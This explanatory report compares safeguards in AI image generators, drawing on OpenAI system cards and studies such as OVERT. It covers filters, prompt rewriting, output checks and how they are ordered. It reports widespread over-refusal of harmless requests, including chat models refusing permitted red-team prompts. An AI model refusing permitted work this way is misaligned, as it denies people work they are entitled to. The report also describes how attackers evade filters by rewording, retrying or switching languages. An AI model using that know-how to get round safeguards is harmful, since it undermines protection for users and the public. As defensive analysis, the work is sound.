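On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, 1.09% of requests to the main version of Images 2.5 produced a violating picture that the user would have seen. The rate was 1.41% for the other version, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and 1.64% for Images 2.0, but these differences are not statistically significant. These rates measure the whole system, so they do not show how much the joint analysis contributed.

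The main version's safeguards missed fewer than 1% of the violating pictures for sexual content, but about 22% for violent and non-violent wrongdoing. Context may explain the difference. Nudity is usually visible in a picture, whereas the harm in a picture that helps with a crime may depend on what someone does with it. This explanation is tentative, because the second figure seems to be based on only seven missed pictures and OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors.

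OpenAI published no false-positive rate for these checks, and using more context creates new ways for them to fail. A check can misinterpret a photograph or connect two unrelated messages. An alarming question early in a conversation may also make a check more likely to block a harmless request later. These errors may explain why the chat model in 4o image generation refused so many permitted requests from red teamers.

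Checking context also reduces privacy. A filter that checks one prompt processes little information about the user, while a joint check analyses family photographs and everything the user has typed so far. The photographs often show people who have never agreed to the service's terms. For biological risks, OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to check conversations after they happen, and it sometimes suspends accounts that show a pattern of misuse. People make 4 billion pictures each week with OpenAI's products. If one in 100,000 led to a human review, staff would read 40,000 conversations a week.

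Checks on identity would be more intrusive still. A provider could ask for a live photograph or an identity document to check whether an uploaded portrait shows the user. Checking whether it shows a particular other person would require a database of faces, including those of people who had never heard of the service. Even a match would not establish consent, because a person can agree to one picture and refuse another. For sexual images of identifiable people, a general ban avoids the need for a database or for guesses about consent, and the people it wrongly refuses lose little by comparison. A general ban on editing photographs of people would be much harder to justify, because most such edits are harmless, such as brightening a face or removing a stranger from the background.

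## Filtering and rewriting compared on the same tests

Most published tests cover either a filter or a rewriter, each with its own prompts and graders, so their results aren't directly comparable. The most detailed of the few tests that cover both is one OpenAI published in April 2026 for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which ran the same prompts through two modes. Instant mode, the standard setting, tries to draw what the user asked for. In thinking mode, the model reasons and can search the web before it draws, and OpenAI trained it to turn adversarial requests into safe ones.

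OpenAI does not explain how thinking mode makes a request safe. The language model may write a milder prompt, as DALL·E 3's rewriter did, or it may change its plan for the picture in some other way. Either way, the user gets a picture instead of a refusal, so thinking mode is the closest thing to prompt rewriting in OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0.

### What each mode lets through

OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce violating images in all the categories it tracks. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The generator produced images even when a check flagged a violation, so OpenAI could determine for each violating image whether the prompt filter would have stopped the request and whether the output check would have withheld the result.

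Instant mode produced 685 violating pictures in 3,112 attempts, or 22.0%. The prompt filter caught 529 of them, a recall of 77.2%. Thinking mode produced 464 in 6,944 attempts, or 6.7%, and the filter caught 222 of those, or 47.8%. Thinking mode had more attempts because OpenAI repeated the prompts after the first run yielded too few violating pictures to measure recall properly.

The share of attempts that still end in a violating picture is

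remaining share = share of violating pictures × (1 − recall)

With only the prompt filter, instant mode leaves 22.0% × (1 − 0.772) = 5.0%. Thinking mode leaves 6.7% without any filter and 6.7% × (1 − 0.478) = 3.5% with the prompt filter. The same calculation works for the output check, whose recall was 87.3% in instant mode and 76.9% in thinking mode.

| Checks in use | Violating pictures left, instant mode | Violating pictures left, thinking mode |
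|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt filter only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Output check only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The filter alone did slightly better than safe transformation alone, 5.0% against 6.7%. That lead depends on where OpenAI set the filter's threshold, since a looser setting would let more through. The filter would probably also have blocked some of the requests behind the roughly 2,400 harmless pictures, but the test did not measure this.

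The output check outperformed both, as expected, because it is based on the finished picture. The prompt filter still reduced violations further. Without it, the share of violating pictures that reach the user would rise from 0.87% to 2.8% in instant mode and nearly double in thinking mode.

With every check on, the two modes are practically equal. Chance alone could produce a much larger gap than the one between 0.87% and 0.84%, given 27 missed pictures in one mode and 58 in the other.

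Recall alone is misleading for comparing the two modes. The two checks together had a recall of 96.1% in instant mode and 87.5% in thinking mode, meaning they caught those shares of the violating pictures. But thinking mode makes far fewer violating pictures, and its recall is lower because it prevents the easy cases before the filter can catch them.

### How far the misses overlap

Combining two checks helps most when they fail on different pictures. OpenAI published enough counts to work out how the violating pictures divide between the two checks.

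| Who caught the violating picture | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Output check only | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Prompt filter only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

If the checks failed independently, the share that both miss would be the product of their separate miss rates:

expected joint misses = (1 − recall of filter) × (1 − recall of output check)

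If the misses were independent, they would overlap in 0.228 × 0.127 = 2.9% of cases in instant mode, or about 20 pictures, and in 0.522 × 0.231 = 12.0% of cases in thinking mode, or about 56 pictures. The actual overlap was slightly larger in instant mode, at 27 pictures, and almost the same as predicted in thinking mode, at 58. The excess of seven pictures in instant mode is weak evidence that the misses are related, because a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in 20.

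Both checks are likely to miss some of the same cases, since certain subjects are difficult for both. For example, a picture that helps with a crime may come from an ordinary prompt and look ordinary too.

This near-independence helps a provider that runs both checks, but it holds for a fixed list of prompts. Someone who keeps rewording a request until a picture appears is searching for prompts that both checks miss, and multiplying the two miss rates is little help in estimating how long that search would take.

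### Why the filter catches less after rewriting

The prompt filter's recall fell from 77.2% in instant mode to 47.8% in thinking mode. If it had stayed at 77.2%, 1.5% of attempts in thinking mode with the filter would have resulted in violations, instead of the actual 3.5%.

The most likely reason is that the filter and the safe transformation work well on the same cases. An example with invented numbers comes close to OpenAI's results. Suppose 100 requests would each produce a violating image, 80 of them obviously harmful and 20 subtle. The filter catches 72 of the obvious requests and 5 of the subtle ones, a recall of 77%. If a rewriter first makes 70 of the obvious requests safe but none of the subtle ones, 10 obvious and 20 subtle requests remain. The filter still catches 90% of the obvious requests and 25% of the subtle ones, but that is now 9 + 5 = 14 out of 30, so its recall falls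 by 30 points to 47%.

The prompt's wording could also explain the prompt filter's lower recall. If thinking mode writes its own prompt for the image tool, that prompt probably uses milder language, which gives the filter less to detect. DALL·E 3's rewriter similarly cut harm scores by a median of about 84%. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the output check doesn't use the prompt to recognise a wound or a naked body, and its recall also fell, from 87.3% to 76.9%. A shift towards subtler cases would explain both drops.

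Grader mistakes may also contribute. If the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless pictures as violating, those errors would make up about 12 of the 685 cases in instant mode but about 32 of the 464 in thinking mode, because thinking mode made many more harmless pictures. Neither check should flag these harmless pictures, so they would lower the measured recall. Judging each picture ten times makes such errors rarer, but doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time.

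Some of the fall from 22.0% to 6.7% may have nothing to do with safety training, because thinking mode also brings in web results, can generate several pictures from a single prompt and spends longer planning each one. A cleaner test would compare the same model with and without rewriting, changing nothing else. Thinking mode's results also come from repeated runs of the same prompts, so 6,944 attempts provide less information than 6,944 different prompts would. Still, a fall of 70% is too large to be an accident of sampling, and OpenAI attributes it to the safety training.

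OpenAI did not test what thinking mode does to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the mode changed a war photographer's legitimate request into a cheerful scene without telling the photographer, the output would still be counted as safe.

### Safe pictures or blocked requests: Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI changed how it reported results. For Images 2.5, it divided the adversarial prompts into those that led to a safe picture, those its checks blocked and those that led to a violating picture the user would have seen. The overall rate of violating pictures was about 1% for the main version, but it varied widely between kinds of content. The table below shows the main version's results, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

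| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown | Blocked, as a share of unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
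| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |

The provider avoided unsafe images almost equally often with sexual and political prompts, but users got different results. Nine in ten sexual requests produced no image, while nine in ten political requests produced a safe one. A plausible reason is that a small change can often make a political request safe, such as replacing the real politician in a misleading scene with an invented one. In a request for pornography, the forbidden part is usually the whole request, so removing it leaves nothing to draw.

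OpenAI does not say how many of the safe pictures came from a deliberate change. Some political prompts may have produced pictures that followed the policy without one. It is also unclear whether "blocked" includes requests that would have produced harmless pictures. If it does, the last column overstates how well the checks work.

The samples are small. The percentages for sexual and political prompts are each consistent with a single violating picture, out of roughly 190 and 280 prompts respectively. The zero for extremism seems to be based on only 39 prompts, too few to conclude that the problem is solved.

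Compared with Images 2.0 on the same prompts, the main version of Images 2.5 produced more safe pictures (77.0% against 75.2%) and blocked fewer requests (21.9% against 23.1%). For hate prompts, blocked requests fell by five percentage points and safe pictures rose by the same amount, while the share of violating pictures stayed at 0.36%. OpenAI marks these changes as statistically significant but did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 60 comparisons, about three would pass its threshold by chance, but twelve did, so the shift is probably real.

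Images 2.0 let through 0.87% or 0.84% in April, depending on the mode, but 1.64% in September, when OpenAI used it as the baseline. Different prompts or a different grader could explain the gap, so neither figure can be assumed to be a property of the product. Users now get a later version, Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on November 4. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it.

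### Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5

Outside researchers have also compared a generator that tends to alter harmful requests with one that relies more on blocking them. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on 315 openly harmful prompts in eight categories. It counted a result as safe if the system refused or an automatic judge found nothing harmful in the picture.

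Nano Banana Pro and Seedream each refused about 21% of the prompts, but the safe rate was 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream. The difference must therefore come from the images they generated, of which about 39% were safe for Nano Banana Pro and 24% for Seedream.

The same publication also has a leaderboard with higher safe rates, 60.00% and 47.94%, which correspond exactly to 189 and 151 of the 315 prompts. The publication's other, lower rates are probably averages that count each category equally. The gap is 12 points in both versions.

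Ma and colleagues describe Nano Banana Pro's approach as "implicit sanitization". Given a prompt that involves nudity, the model tends to reinterpret the request or leave out the explicit parts. It often neutralises hateful and humiliating content too. With violent prompts, it usually removes the gore but keeps the dangerous scene, so the judge still marks many of the images as unsafe. Similarly, when DALL·E 3 softened the prompt about a starving child, the rewritten text still included the child's broken bones.

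When a request gets past Seedream's filters, by contrast, the picture often contains distorted or abstract bodies, which suggests that no part of the system was guiding the image towards a safe alternative.

A harder test complicates the comparison. Ma and colleagues used two published methods for producing adversarial prompts, with 100 prompts from each method in each of three categories. The more effective method gave these results:

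| Category and system | Refused | Harmful picture | Safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Nano Banana Pro | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Nudity, Seedream 4.5 | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Violence and gore, Nano Banana Pro | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Violence and gore, Seedream 4.5 | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Hate, Nano Banana Pro | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Hate, Seedream 4.5 | 11% | 84% | 5% |

On average, Nano Banana Pro produced harmful pictures less often than Seedream, 28% against 38%. The difference comes entirely from hate prompts, of which Seedream refused only 11%. Seedream refused more than half of the nudity and violence prompts and let through fewer harmful pictures than Nano Banana Pro in both categories. Filtering worked for subjects the filter recognised but failed badly for those it didn't. Rewriting gave steadier results, with a quarter to a third of attempts producing a harmful picture in each category.

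Ma and colleagues saw only each system's responses, so they inferred the mechanisms. The two companies also use different models and have different content policies, and a company that permits more satire would do worse on hate prompts whichever method it used. The researchers sent each adversarial prompt only once, so the results don't cover people who try again after a refusal.

### OVERT: harmless requests that look harmful

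None of these tests measures how much the safeguards hinder people making harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 4,600 prompts that sound risky but are harmless, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

The researchers built most of the collection from an existing set of harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into requests for pictures and discarded any that seemed genuinely harmful. For violence and discrimination, where the existing questions were too tame or too silly, Gemini wrote new prompts. People then checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category they judged at least 92% of the prompts Gemini had passed to be harmless. Finally, the researchers gave each prompt to another model eight times and kept those it often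 refused. Refusal rates on the collection are therefore much higher than ordinary users would see.

The main test used 1,800 of the prompts, 200 in each of nine categories. Cheng and colleagues counted error messages, written refusals and blacked-out pictures as refusals. They tested DALL·E 3 both through the API and inside ChatGPT. They told it to use their wording unchanged, so its results mostly reflect filters and refusals. They checked 100 prompts per category by hand for ChatGPT.

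| Harmless prompts refused | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1-Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0% | 7.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Public information about organisations | 17.5% | 22.0% | 91.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 9.5% | 5.5% | 47.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 11.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 18.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 4.0% |
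| Sexual content | 68.0% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| Illegal activities | 48.0% | 42.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 1.5% |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5% | 20.0% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Violence | 32.5% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 86.5% | 1.5% |
| **Average** | **29.1%** | **18.5%** | **51.7%** | **35.9%** | **2.0%** |

Which harmless prompts a system refuses depends on what its check examines. FLUX1.1-Pro relies on a check of the finished picture, according to Cheng and colleagues. It refused most of the harmless prompts about violence, whose pictures presumably looked violent, and almost none of those about publicly available information on organisations, which has no typical appearance. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT did nearly the opposite.

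The same image model refused 18.5% of the prompts through the API and 51.7% in ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the filters are set more strictly for the general public. The chat model's own refusals may matter just as much, since OpenAI (2025) found that these refusals noticeably increased over-refusal in red teamers' conversations with 4o image generation.

To test whether the refusals improved safety, the researchers also had Gemini rewrite the harmless prompts into 1,785 openly harmful ones. A response counted as safe if the system refused or if a majority of three vision-language models judged the picture harmless.

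| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Safer systems also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and these refusals, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the systems in the same order. They call this a fundamental trade-off, which is true of a single filter with an adjustable threshold. Between systems, the trade-off is looser than the correlation suggests, because DALL·E 3's API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro and responded more safely to harmful ones. A provider with a poor filter can therefore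 become safer and refuse fewer harmless prompts by switching to a better filter.

In one category, illegal activities, the checks refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74.0% of the harmless prompts and 67.0% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. The checks blocked a request for a video game scene about planning smuggling routes but allowed its realistic counterpart, which described people around a large map in a dim warehouse. The researchers see this as a critical flaw, but it may partly reflect faulty labels, since a picture of people looking at a map is not obviously harmful.

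Some of the "harmless" prompts are debatable too. Between 5% and 11% of them produced a picture that the three models judged harmful, and for copyright the rate reached 24.5%. OVERT treats the use of protected material for teaching as fair, but not every provider does. Cheng and colleagues show how to adapt the collection to another policy by changing the instructions to Gemini. For a provider that allows only the works of dead authors, the prompts use *Hamlet* and Van Gogh instead of video games and software.

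### What rewriting did to refusals and to meaning

Cheng and colleagues then tried to fix these mistaken refusals by rewriting the prompts. They used Gemini to reword the harmless prompts in two categories to sound less alarming, and people judged whether each new version kept the original meaning.

| Harmless prompts refused | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 50.5% |
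| Sexual content, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Sexual content, FLUX1.1-Pro | 62.0% | 41.9% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| Illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 74.0% | 3.0% |
| Illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro | 72.5% | 46.0% |

Refusals fell in every case, and almost to zero in two. But only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts about sexual content and 44.0% of those about illegal activities kept their meaning.

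Gemini rewrote prompts in two main ways. Adding a safe setting, such as a science lesson, while keeping the sensitive words usually preserved the prompt's meaning. Replacing the sensitive words with vague ones often changed it.

In the tests of ChatGPT on illegal activities, 26% of the harmless requests led to a picture before rewriting and 97% did afterwards. But only 44% of the new prompts kept their meaning, so at most 44% of users could have received what they asked for. Even if all the refusals fell on faithful rewrites, at least 41% did, up from 26% before rewriting.

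For Imagen 3 in the same category, the equivalent range is 42% to 44%, down from the 52% of original prompts that worked without rewriting. Refusals almost disappeared, but rewriting left users worse off because it also distorted prompts that the system would have accepted. For sexual content in ChatGPT, the share of prompts that worked went from 63.5% to between 59% and 66%, which is no clear change. All of this assumes that the pictures followed their prompts.

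The new wording about illegal activities had the least effect on FLUX1.1-Pro. Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3 both filter text, and the milder wording passed their filters. A check on the finished picture gives a different result only if the picture changes.

If a few tactful words can cut refusals of harmless prompts from 74% to 3%, they may have a similar effect on harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues did not rewrite their harmful prompts, so OVERT doesn't measure how much safety a provider would lose by rewriting prompts.

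### The layers side by side

The figures below come from different prompts and graders, so they show each layer's strengths and drawbacks but cannot be used to rank the layers.

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Listed names and explicit terms | Synonyms, altered names, and scenes in which no single word is harmful | Blocks medical and everyday uses of listed words |
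| Prompt classifier or language-model check | In Images 2.0, 77% of violating pictures in instant mode and 48% in thinking mode | Requests that sound harmless, and details the generator adds | Two text classifiers blocked 0.2% and 15.6% of harmless prompts in the test by Kim and colleagues |
| Refusal by the chat model | Requests that look suspicious in the light of the conversation | Little extra benefit on everyday prompts with 4o image generation | Lowered 4o's score for permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856 in red teamers' conversations |
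| Rewriting or safe transformation | Violating pictures fell from 22.0% in instant mode to 6.7% in thinking mode | Harm that survives milder wording, and words the user wants displayed | An altered picture; in OVERT, 44% to 66% of rewritten prompts kept their meaning |
| Output check | In Images 2.0, 87% of violating pictures in instant mode and 77% in thinking mode | Harm the picture alone does not show, such as missing consent | Withholds a finished picture; FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of OVERT's harmless prompts about violence |

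## The order in which filters and rewriters run

When a service both filters and rewrites prompts, the order determines whether the filter checks the user's prompt or the rewritten one. The two can be very different. In Microsoft's example for DALL·E 3 on Azure, the rewriter expanded the user's six-word prompt, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", to 86 words.

### One harmless prompt, two orders

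A filter that runs before the rewriter checks the user's six-word prompt, finds nothing wrong and passes it on. The rewriter then expands the prompt into a much longer text, which no filter checks. A filter that runs after the rewriter checks the exact text the generator will receive, but not the user's original prompt.

Either order can go wrong, even on a harmless prompt. Suppose a user asks for a skyline, and the service has a crude blocklist that includes "needle" to stop pictures of drug use. A filter that runs before the rewriter lets the prompt through, but one that runs after it blocks the prompt if the rewriter has added the Space Needle. The user is then refused over a word they never typed.

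Suppose the user had mentioned that the painting was for a birthday card. The rewriter might leave this out because it doesn't affect the picture, and a filter that runs after the rewriter wouldn't receive it. That hardly matters here, but a stated purpose is sometimes the only sign of harm, as when a user asks for an ordinary-looking photograph of a long queue and says it is meant to keep people away from a polling station.

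Rewriting can also hide intent by making the language milder. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked three models that can both write and draw to rephrase 30 harmful prompts, then scored the results with Perspective API. The average toxicity score fell from 0.368 to 0.247 with Bagel, 0.210 with Janus and 0.117 with Janus Pro, although the researchers had suspected that such models would add toxic details. A filter that blocked everything above 0.3 would block a prompt with the average score before rephrasing but allow it afterwards.

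Janus Pro wrote the mildest rephrased prompts, but it generated unsafe images from the original 30 prompts more often than any other model in the study, in 61% of attempts without external safeguards. Leng and colleagues did not report results for images generated from the rephrased prompts, so some of the drop in toxicity may reflect a real reduction in harm.

Filtering before rewriting saves time. Latent Guard needs about a millisecond, while a language model can take several seconds to write a prompt, so it makes sense to first reject requests that rewriting can't fix. But a strict filter placed first, such as a blocklist of famous names, would also stop requests that the rewriter could have fixed. The first filter should therefore block only requests that would have little left after editing, such as those for pornography.

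### Checking both versions

Azure ran the rewriter first. Microsoft documented three steps for DALL·E 3:

1. A language model revised the prompt to improve quality and add safety guidance.
2. The content filter evaluated the prompt and, where applicable, the finished image.
3. If the filter blocked the request, the service returned the category of harm and its severity.

Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, an older version of the guidance, calls filtering "a secondary step before image generation". Running the filter after the rewriter lets it catch anything the rewriter adds. Neither version mentions a separate check of the user's original wording.

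According to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewriter in Google's service for developers is on by default for several Imagen models, but developers can turn it off. A provider that allows this can't depend on rewriting for safety, and its filter has to handle both short original prompts and long rewritten ones.

ChatGPT has checks both before and after the prompt is rewritten. With DALL·E 3, classifiers examined the messages between ChatGPT and the user, and Villa and colleagues concluded that another text filter ran after rewriting. OpenAI says the second check in ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers all the text and pictures that the image tool receives. That should include any new prompt the chat model has written.

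Checking both versions catches more harmful requests but also adds mistakes. If r₁ is the filter's recall on the original prompts, r₂ its recall on the rewritten ones and r₁₂ the share of harmful requests it catches in both versions, then

recall with both checks = r₁ + r₂ − r₁₂

Suppose a filter would catch 70 of 100 harmful requests by checking the original wording and 50 by checking the rewritten wording, with 40 requests caught by both checks. Running both checks would catch 70 + 50 − 40 = 80 requests. If each check also blocks 2% of harmless requests, the combined false-positive rate is between 2% and 4%, depending on how many harmless requests both checks block.

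A filter that flags the original prompt can trigger a rewrite instead of blocking the request. In VALOR, the rewritten prompt replaces the original only if it passes another safety check. Zhao and colleagues give results only for the whole system, so the value of that extra check is unclear. A language model could also compare both versions and judge whether the rewriter had removed the harmful part. OpenAI's system cards and Microsoft's guidance contain no test of the same filter before and after rewriting, so they don't show how much a provider gains from checking both versions.

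A filter can also check the prompt's embedding instead of the original or rewritten text, as *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does. This brings the check closer to what the image model uses.

### What an output check adds

An output check works whether the prompt filter runs before or after the rewriter, because it examines the picture. It can catch details that the rewriter or the image model added, and phrases that the text encoder handled wrongly. It can't detect a purpose that the rewriter removed from the prompt, so the photograph of the queue would probably pass. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the prompt and output checks each caught violating pictures that the other missed.

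DALL·E 3's output check for racy images shows that a prompt is an unreliable guide to the picture. OpenAI trained the first version on images whose labels came mainly from their prompts. It then tested each version on 64 difficult racy images, many with only a small offensive area. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Version of the classifier | Racy images caught | Share of the 64 |
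|---|---|---|
| Labels mainly from prompts | 1 | 1.6% |
| The same, checking three parts of each image | 2 | 3.1% |
| Better training settings, one view of each image | 7 | 10.9% |
| Labels corrected by examining the images | 24 | 37.5% |
| More corrected data | 31 | 48.4% |
| Added training images with small offensive areas | 41 | 64.1% |
| The same, checking three parts of each image | 50 | 78.1% |

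Correcting the labels produced the largest single gain, 17 images, but other changes also helped. OpenAI replaced a fifth of each harmless image with part of a racy one to train the classifier to detect small racy areas. It also made copies with a harmless picture in the same place, so that the classifier couldn't just learn to recognise a pasted rectangle. Checking three overlapping parts of each image helped with pictures that weren't square, because the original method covered only the centre.

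The first version did much better on ordinary cases, catching 73.5% of racy images from early users. Labels based on prompts therefore worked for many images and failed mainly on the hard ones. The 1.6% is the recall of an image classifier, not of a prompt filter.

A provider with access to the generator can also check the picture before it is finished. Besides checking the embedding, *InGuard* examines an estimate of the final picture partway through generation. Across five open models, the complete system had a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, which matched or exceeded that of checks outside the generator. It also disturbed 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests than those checks did.

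### The cost of a second rewriter

A provider could also add a second rewriter. In OpenAI's trial with DALL·E 3, this raised the compliance score from 64.0 to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. Even with untuned instructions, adding a second rewriter produced scores of 71.6 and 71.1, so the extra pass helped much more than tuning. OpenAI still launched with one rewriter because of trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience.

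These scores measure how well the prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines for describing people, so they don't show that a second rewriter would prevent more harmful pictures. Adding one would also complicate the order. A filter between the two rewriters would no longer check the prompt that the generator receives, while a filter at the end would check the user's prompt only after it had been rewritten twice.

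### Translation before checking

Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 accepted adversarial prompts more often in some languages with little text online. In one language, such prompts produced more than twice as many harmful images as in English. The researchers suggest detecting prompts in other languages and translating them into English before any safety check.

The translation needs to come before the rewriter, because the rewriter was one of the weak points. A filter placed after the rewriter would have received English anyway, since DALL·E 3 already wrote its new prompts in English. Villa and colleagues did not test translating before the rewriter.

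Newer generators make the problem more pressing. When Leng and colleagues translated their 30 prompts into Chinese, two Stable Diffusion 3.5 models produced no unsafe pictures because they couldn't interpret the language. Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U could interpret it, and 18% to 24% of their pictures were unsafe.

Translation adds delay and its own errors. *CREST* (2025), which used translated data to train a multilingual safety filter, notes that translation can lose cultural cues and change how toxic a text seems. In tests of language models, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that prompts adapted to local groups, institutions and events exposed failures that translated prompts missed. It also found that the Llama model failed most often in English.

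If only the filter receives the translation, it again checks a different text from the one the generator uses. If the generator also receives it, a request for a shop sign in Tamil may produce a sign in English.

Imagen translates prompts in supported languages into English but, according to Google's *Set text prompt language*, uses text in unsupported languages unchanged. Google doesn't present this translation as a safety measure, and it doesn't help with unsupported languages. Stability AI's *Supported Prompt Languages* asks users to write in English, partly for safety, which is simpler for the company but excludes many people.

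The alternative is to train the filter in more languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a text filter that missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. Its developers first added translations of harmful prompts only, and the filter learned to treat any non-Latin script as suspicious, confidently flagging even the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They then balanced harmful and harmless examples in every language. The filter was not specific to images, but an image service could make the same mistake if it added only harmful examples in other languages.

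### The same guard across products

Providers often use different safeguards for different products. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL·E 3 had different safeguards in the API and in ChatGPT. Villa and colleagues sent 84 adversarial prompts to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. Both models accepted 47 and rejected 18. Of the other 19, DALL·E 3 alone accepted eight and DALL·E 2 alone accepted 11. Chance may explain some of the differences, because DALL·E 3's rewriter did not always rewrite a prompt the same way.

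A person who gets a refusal from one product can try another, and comparing the answers may reveal which safeguard is missing. Villa and colleagues therefore recommend building checks as separate modules and adding the newest ones to older products. This would also spread improvements faster, but a mistake in a shared module would affect every product that uses it.

Checks on the embedding are harder to share because each one depends on a particular text encoder. The researchers suggest that an older generator could run the newer encoder just for the safety check, though this would take extra computation. They did not test whether sharing a guard reduces harmful images. Microsoft offers input and output moderation across all its image models on Azure, but customers can adjust the safeguards, so two services with the same filter may still block different prompts.

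### Refusals that reveal less

Azure returns a category and severity, which helps an honest user correct a prompt but also gives an attacker feedback. After a vague refusal, an honest user may not know what to change. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on a Google forum, a developer had requested a close-up of a man named John Smith with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The developer had chosen a setting meant to block only high-risk content and had asked for an explanation of any block. The service withheld all the images, suggested rephrasing the prompt and gave a numeric support code, so the developer couldn't tell whether the name, the face or something else had caused the block. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are.

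Response times can also reveal information, because an early filter usually responds sooner than a late one. Villa and colleagues propose hiding this difference by choosing a typical response time for a successful request and delaying the refusal until then. Random delays would work less well because someone could average them out over many attempts. The researchers checked whether standard statistical distributions matched the successful response times of DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3's API and ChatGPT, and found no clear evidence against the match. They did not test the delays in a working service. The delays would make people with harmless prompts wait as long for a refusal as for a picture.

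Another proposal is to delete the rewritten prompt from the chat model's memory once the image generator has used it. The chat model then can't disclose the text, no matter how someone asks. It also can't use the text when the user wants a small change to the picture, so the researchers suggest restoring it temporarily for such requests. This idea is also untested.

A reasonable compromise is to tell users the broad category of the problem and how to appeal, but not the exact score, the matching word or the stage that blocked the prompt.

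### Review of repeated attempts

Checks that judge each prompt separately can miss a person who keeps rewording the same request. Villa and colleagues suggest looking for accounts whose consecutive prompts are unusually similar and alternate between being refused and succeeding. They leave designing and testing such a system to future research.

Stopping an account after 10 attempts instead of 100 would cut the chance of at least one violating image from 58% to about 8%, if attempts are independent and each has a 0.87% chance of success. But a person who used ten accounts for 10 attempts each would again have a 58% chance, and Villa and colleagues warn that well-funded attackers can easily change accounts or internet addresses.

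The simplest version is a temporary list of rejected prompts, which blocks exact repeats, but not paraphrases, without running the other checks again. This saves computing power and interferes with attempts to measure the filters. Because entries expire, a mistaken rejection doesn't last forever.

Designers also send many similar prompts while they adjust a colour or a pose, and an over-strict filter can give them the same mixture of refusals and successes. Suspending an account on that evidence alone would punish people for the filter's mistakes. A human reviewer could often tell the difference, but only by reading the user's earlier requests. OpenAI suspends some accounts for continued misuse, but its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how many suspensions were mistaken or how often suspended users returned under another account.
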